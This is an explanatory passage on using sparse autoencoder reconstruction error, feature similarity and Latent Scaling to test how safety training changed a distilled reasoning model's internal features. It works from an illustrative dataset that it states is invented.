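All numbers in this example are invented. The frozen layer 15 SAE gives the following FVU values, with start markers left out:

| Text | Distilled model | Aligned model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 0.260 | 0.263 | 0.262 |
| Reasoning on mathematics | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Harmful requests with responses | 0.240 | 0.310 | 0.250 |
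| Harmless look-alikes with responses | 0.235 | 0.270 | 0.244 |

The error is higher in the aligned model than in the distilled model, by 0.015 (7.5%) on mathematical reasoning and by 0.070 (29%) on harmful requests.

The control model's error on mathematical reasoning is 0.213, so further training on harmless text accounts for 0.013 of the 0.015 rise, leaving 0.002. On harmful requests, it accounts for 0.010 of the rise, leaving 0.060. The change specific to safety training therefore seems almost entirely confined to harmful requests and text that resembles them.

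The excess on harmless look-alikes is 0.026, a little less than half the excess on harmful requests. This would fit the behaviour of the real RealSafe-R1-8B, where refusals rose by 29 percentage points on safe prompts and by 62.5 on unsafe ones. "Requests that look harmful" would describe where the features changed more accurately than "harmful requests".

Sampling error can still make a small difference look meaningful or hide a real one. Tokens from the same conversation are not independent, so the researcher should estimate this error by resampling whole conversations. Suppose the standard error is 0.003 for each difference on mathematical reasoning. The rise of 0.015 is then five standard errors above zero, but the 0.002 by which it exceeds the control's rise is less than one standard error. Testing only against zero would therefore credit alignment with a highly significant effect on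 mathematics that further training of any kind would also have produced.

The separate scores show where in the conversation the change occurs. If answers make up 10% of the tokens in the harmful conversations, their FVU would have to rise from 0.24 to 0.94 to produce the overall rise of 0.070 on their own. A rise that large is unlikely, so the change probably extends into the reasoning or the prompt. JumpReLU also lets L0 vary, so the researcher should compare it in the same way.

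### What the similarity score adds

Calculating the MMCS, the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match in the other SAE, requires an SAE trained on the aligned model. Comparing this SAE with the public one is fair only if both were trained on the same text, with the same number of tokens and the same settings. Because the public SAE has so little documentation, it is safer to train new SAEs on both models and use the public one only for transfer. The training text for the new SAEs should include harmful requests so that they can learn refusal features.

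Suppose the average MMCS is 0.78 between the two models, 0.80 between SAEs trained on the distilled model from different seeds, and 0.07 for random directions. On a scale where random directions score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the similarity between models is (0.78 − 0.07) / 0.93, or 0.76, and the similarity between seeds is about 0.78. Nearly all of the disagreement between the two models' dictionaries would therefore exist without alignment.

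Whether the remaining difference of 0.02 is real depends on how much the null comparisons vary between seeds. Even if it is real, a difference in the average doesn't determine how many features changed. If some features fell from 0.80 to the random level of 0.07 and the rest stayed the same, about 900 of the 32,768 features (2.7%) would have changed. If instead every feature had rotated by the same angle, that angle would be about 13°, since 0.80 × cos 13° is about 0.78.

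The reconstruction errors make the uniform rotation less likely. If every feature rotated by 13 degrees and other features did not compensate, the SAE would miss 5% of each feature's squared length. On mathematical reasoning, where the SAE explains 80% of the variance, this would raise the FVU by about 0.04. The FVU rose by only 0.015, and most of that rise also appeared in the control. A change in a limited number of features, most of them active on harmful requests, fits both measurements better.

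### Why the change could still be drift

A frozen SAE can reconstruct stronger or weaker versions of its own features without additional error, so the rise in error on harmful requests suggests a direction missing from its dictionary. That direction may be new, or it may have existed in the distilled model all along. An SAE trained on mathematics may never have learned the direction for refusal, in which case safety training could raise the error just by making that direction more active.

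Any of the following changes would raise the FVU on harmful requests from 0.24 to 0.31. The last column gives the result of Latent Scaling, which measures how strongly the parent uses a direction relative to the new model:

| Explanation | What changes on harmful requests | Latent Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New direction | A direction that the distilled model never used adds variance equal to 10% of the previous total | 0 |
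| Drift in a direction that the SAE had missed | A direction that carried 2% of the variance becomes 2.5 times as strong | 0.41 |
| Rotation | Features that carry 30% of the variance turn by 29 degrees | 0.88 |

For the new direction, the error grows from 0.24 to 0.34 and the total variance from 1 to 1.10, which gives an FVU of 0.31. For drift, the missing direction's variance grows from 0.02 to about 0.12, because variance increases with the square of the strength, and this also brings the error to 0.34 and the total variance to 1.10. Since the SAE's error is the same in both cases, measuring FVU more precisely would not distinguish them.

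The natural next test is therefore to compute the Latent Scaling ratio for each feature of the aligned model's SAE that is active on harmful requests and has no close match in the distilled model's dictionaries. A ratio near 0.4 or 0.9 would show that the feature is not an entirely new direction.

A ratio near zero would be less conclusive, because Latent Scaling can't detect a direction that existed before alignment but was active on different tokens. The distilled model's refusals allow a further check. It fully refused about 49 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. If the direction is more active in the distilled model on those prompts than on the ones it answered, its refusals already involved this direction before alignment.

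The researcher can then strengthen the direction in the distilled model and count refusals, with random directions of equal length as a control. If the model starts to refuse harmful requests, it already had both the direction and the later computation that turns it into a refusal. If the model doesn't start to refuse, the direction could still have existed before alignment, with only the later computation being new, as in the backtracking experiments on the pretrained Llama model.

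All of these tests should also be run at layer 23, especially on the last tokens of the reasoning. If the error there rises much more than at layer 15, alignment probably affects the late suppression of refusal that Yin and colleagues describe. If the whole change already appears on the prompt tokens at layer 15, alignment has probably altered how the model recognises harmful requests.

### What to report

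Other researchers can judge such a comparison only if they know the following:

- The exact versions of both models, the parent of the distilled model, and the data, learning rate and number of updates in the alignment training.
- How much the behaviour changed: refusals of harmful and harmless requests, reasoning accuracy and the length of the models' own answers.
- The SAE's layer, number of features, sparsity rule, training text and number of training tokens, with its FVU and L0 on the distilled model.
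- The source of each test text, which model wrote the responses, the chat template, and the number of conversations and tokens in each part.
- Which tokens the researcher left out, and the results with those tokens included.
- FVU, L0 and the increase in next-token loss for every model and every part of the conversation, as raw values instead of only differences.
- Every null comparison, not only the average, with the number of seeds, the random baseline and the share of dead features.
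- The rule for calling a feature changed, whether the researcher set it before seeing the results, and how many features the test covered.
- The results of Latent Scaling and steering for each feature described as new, including those that failed.
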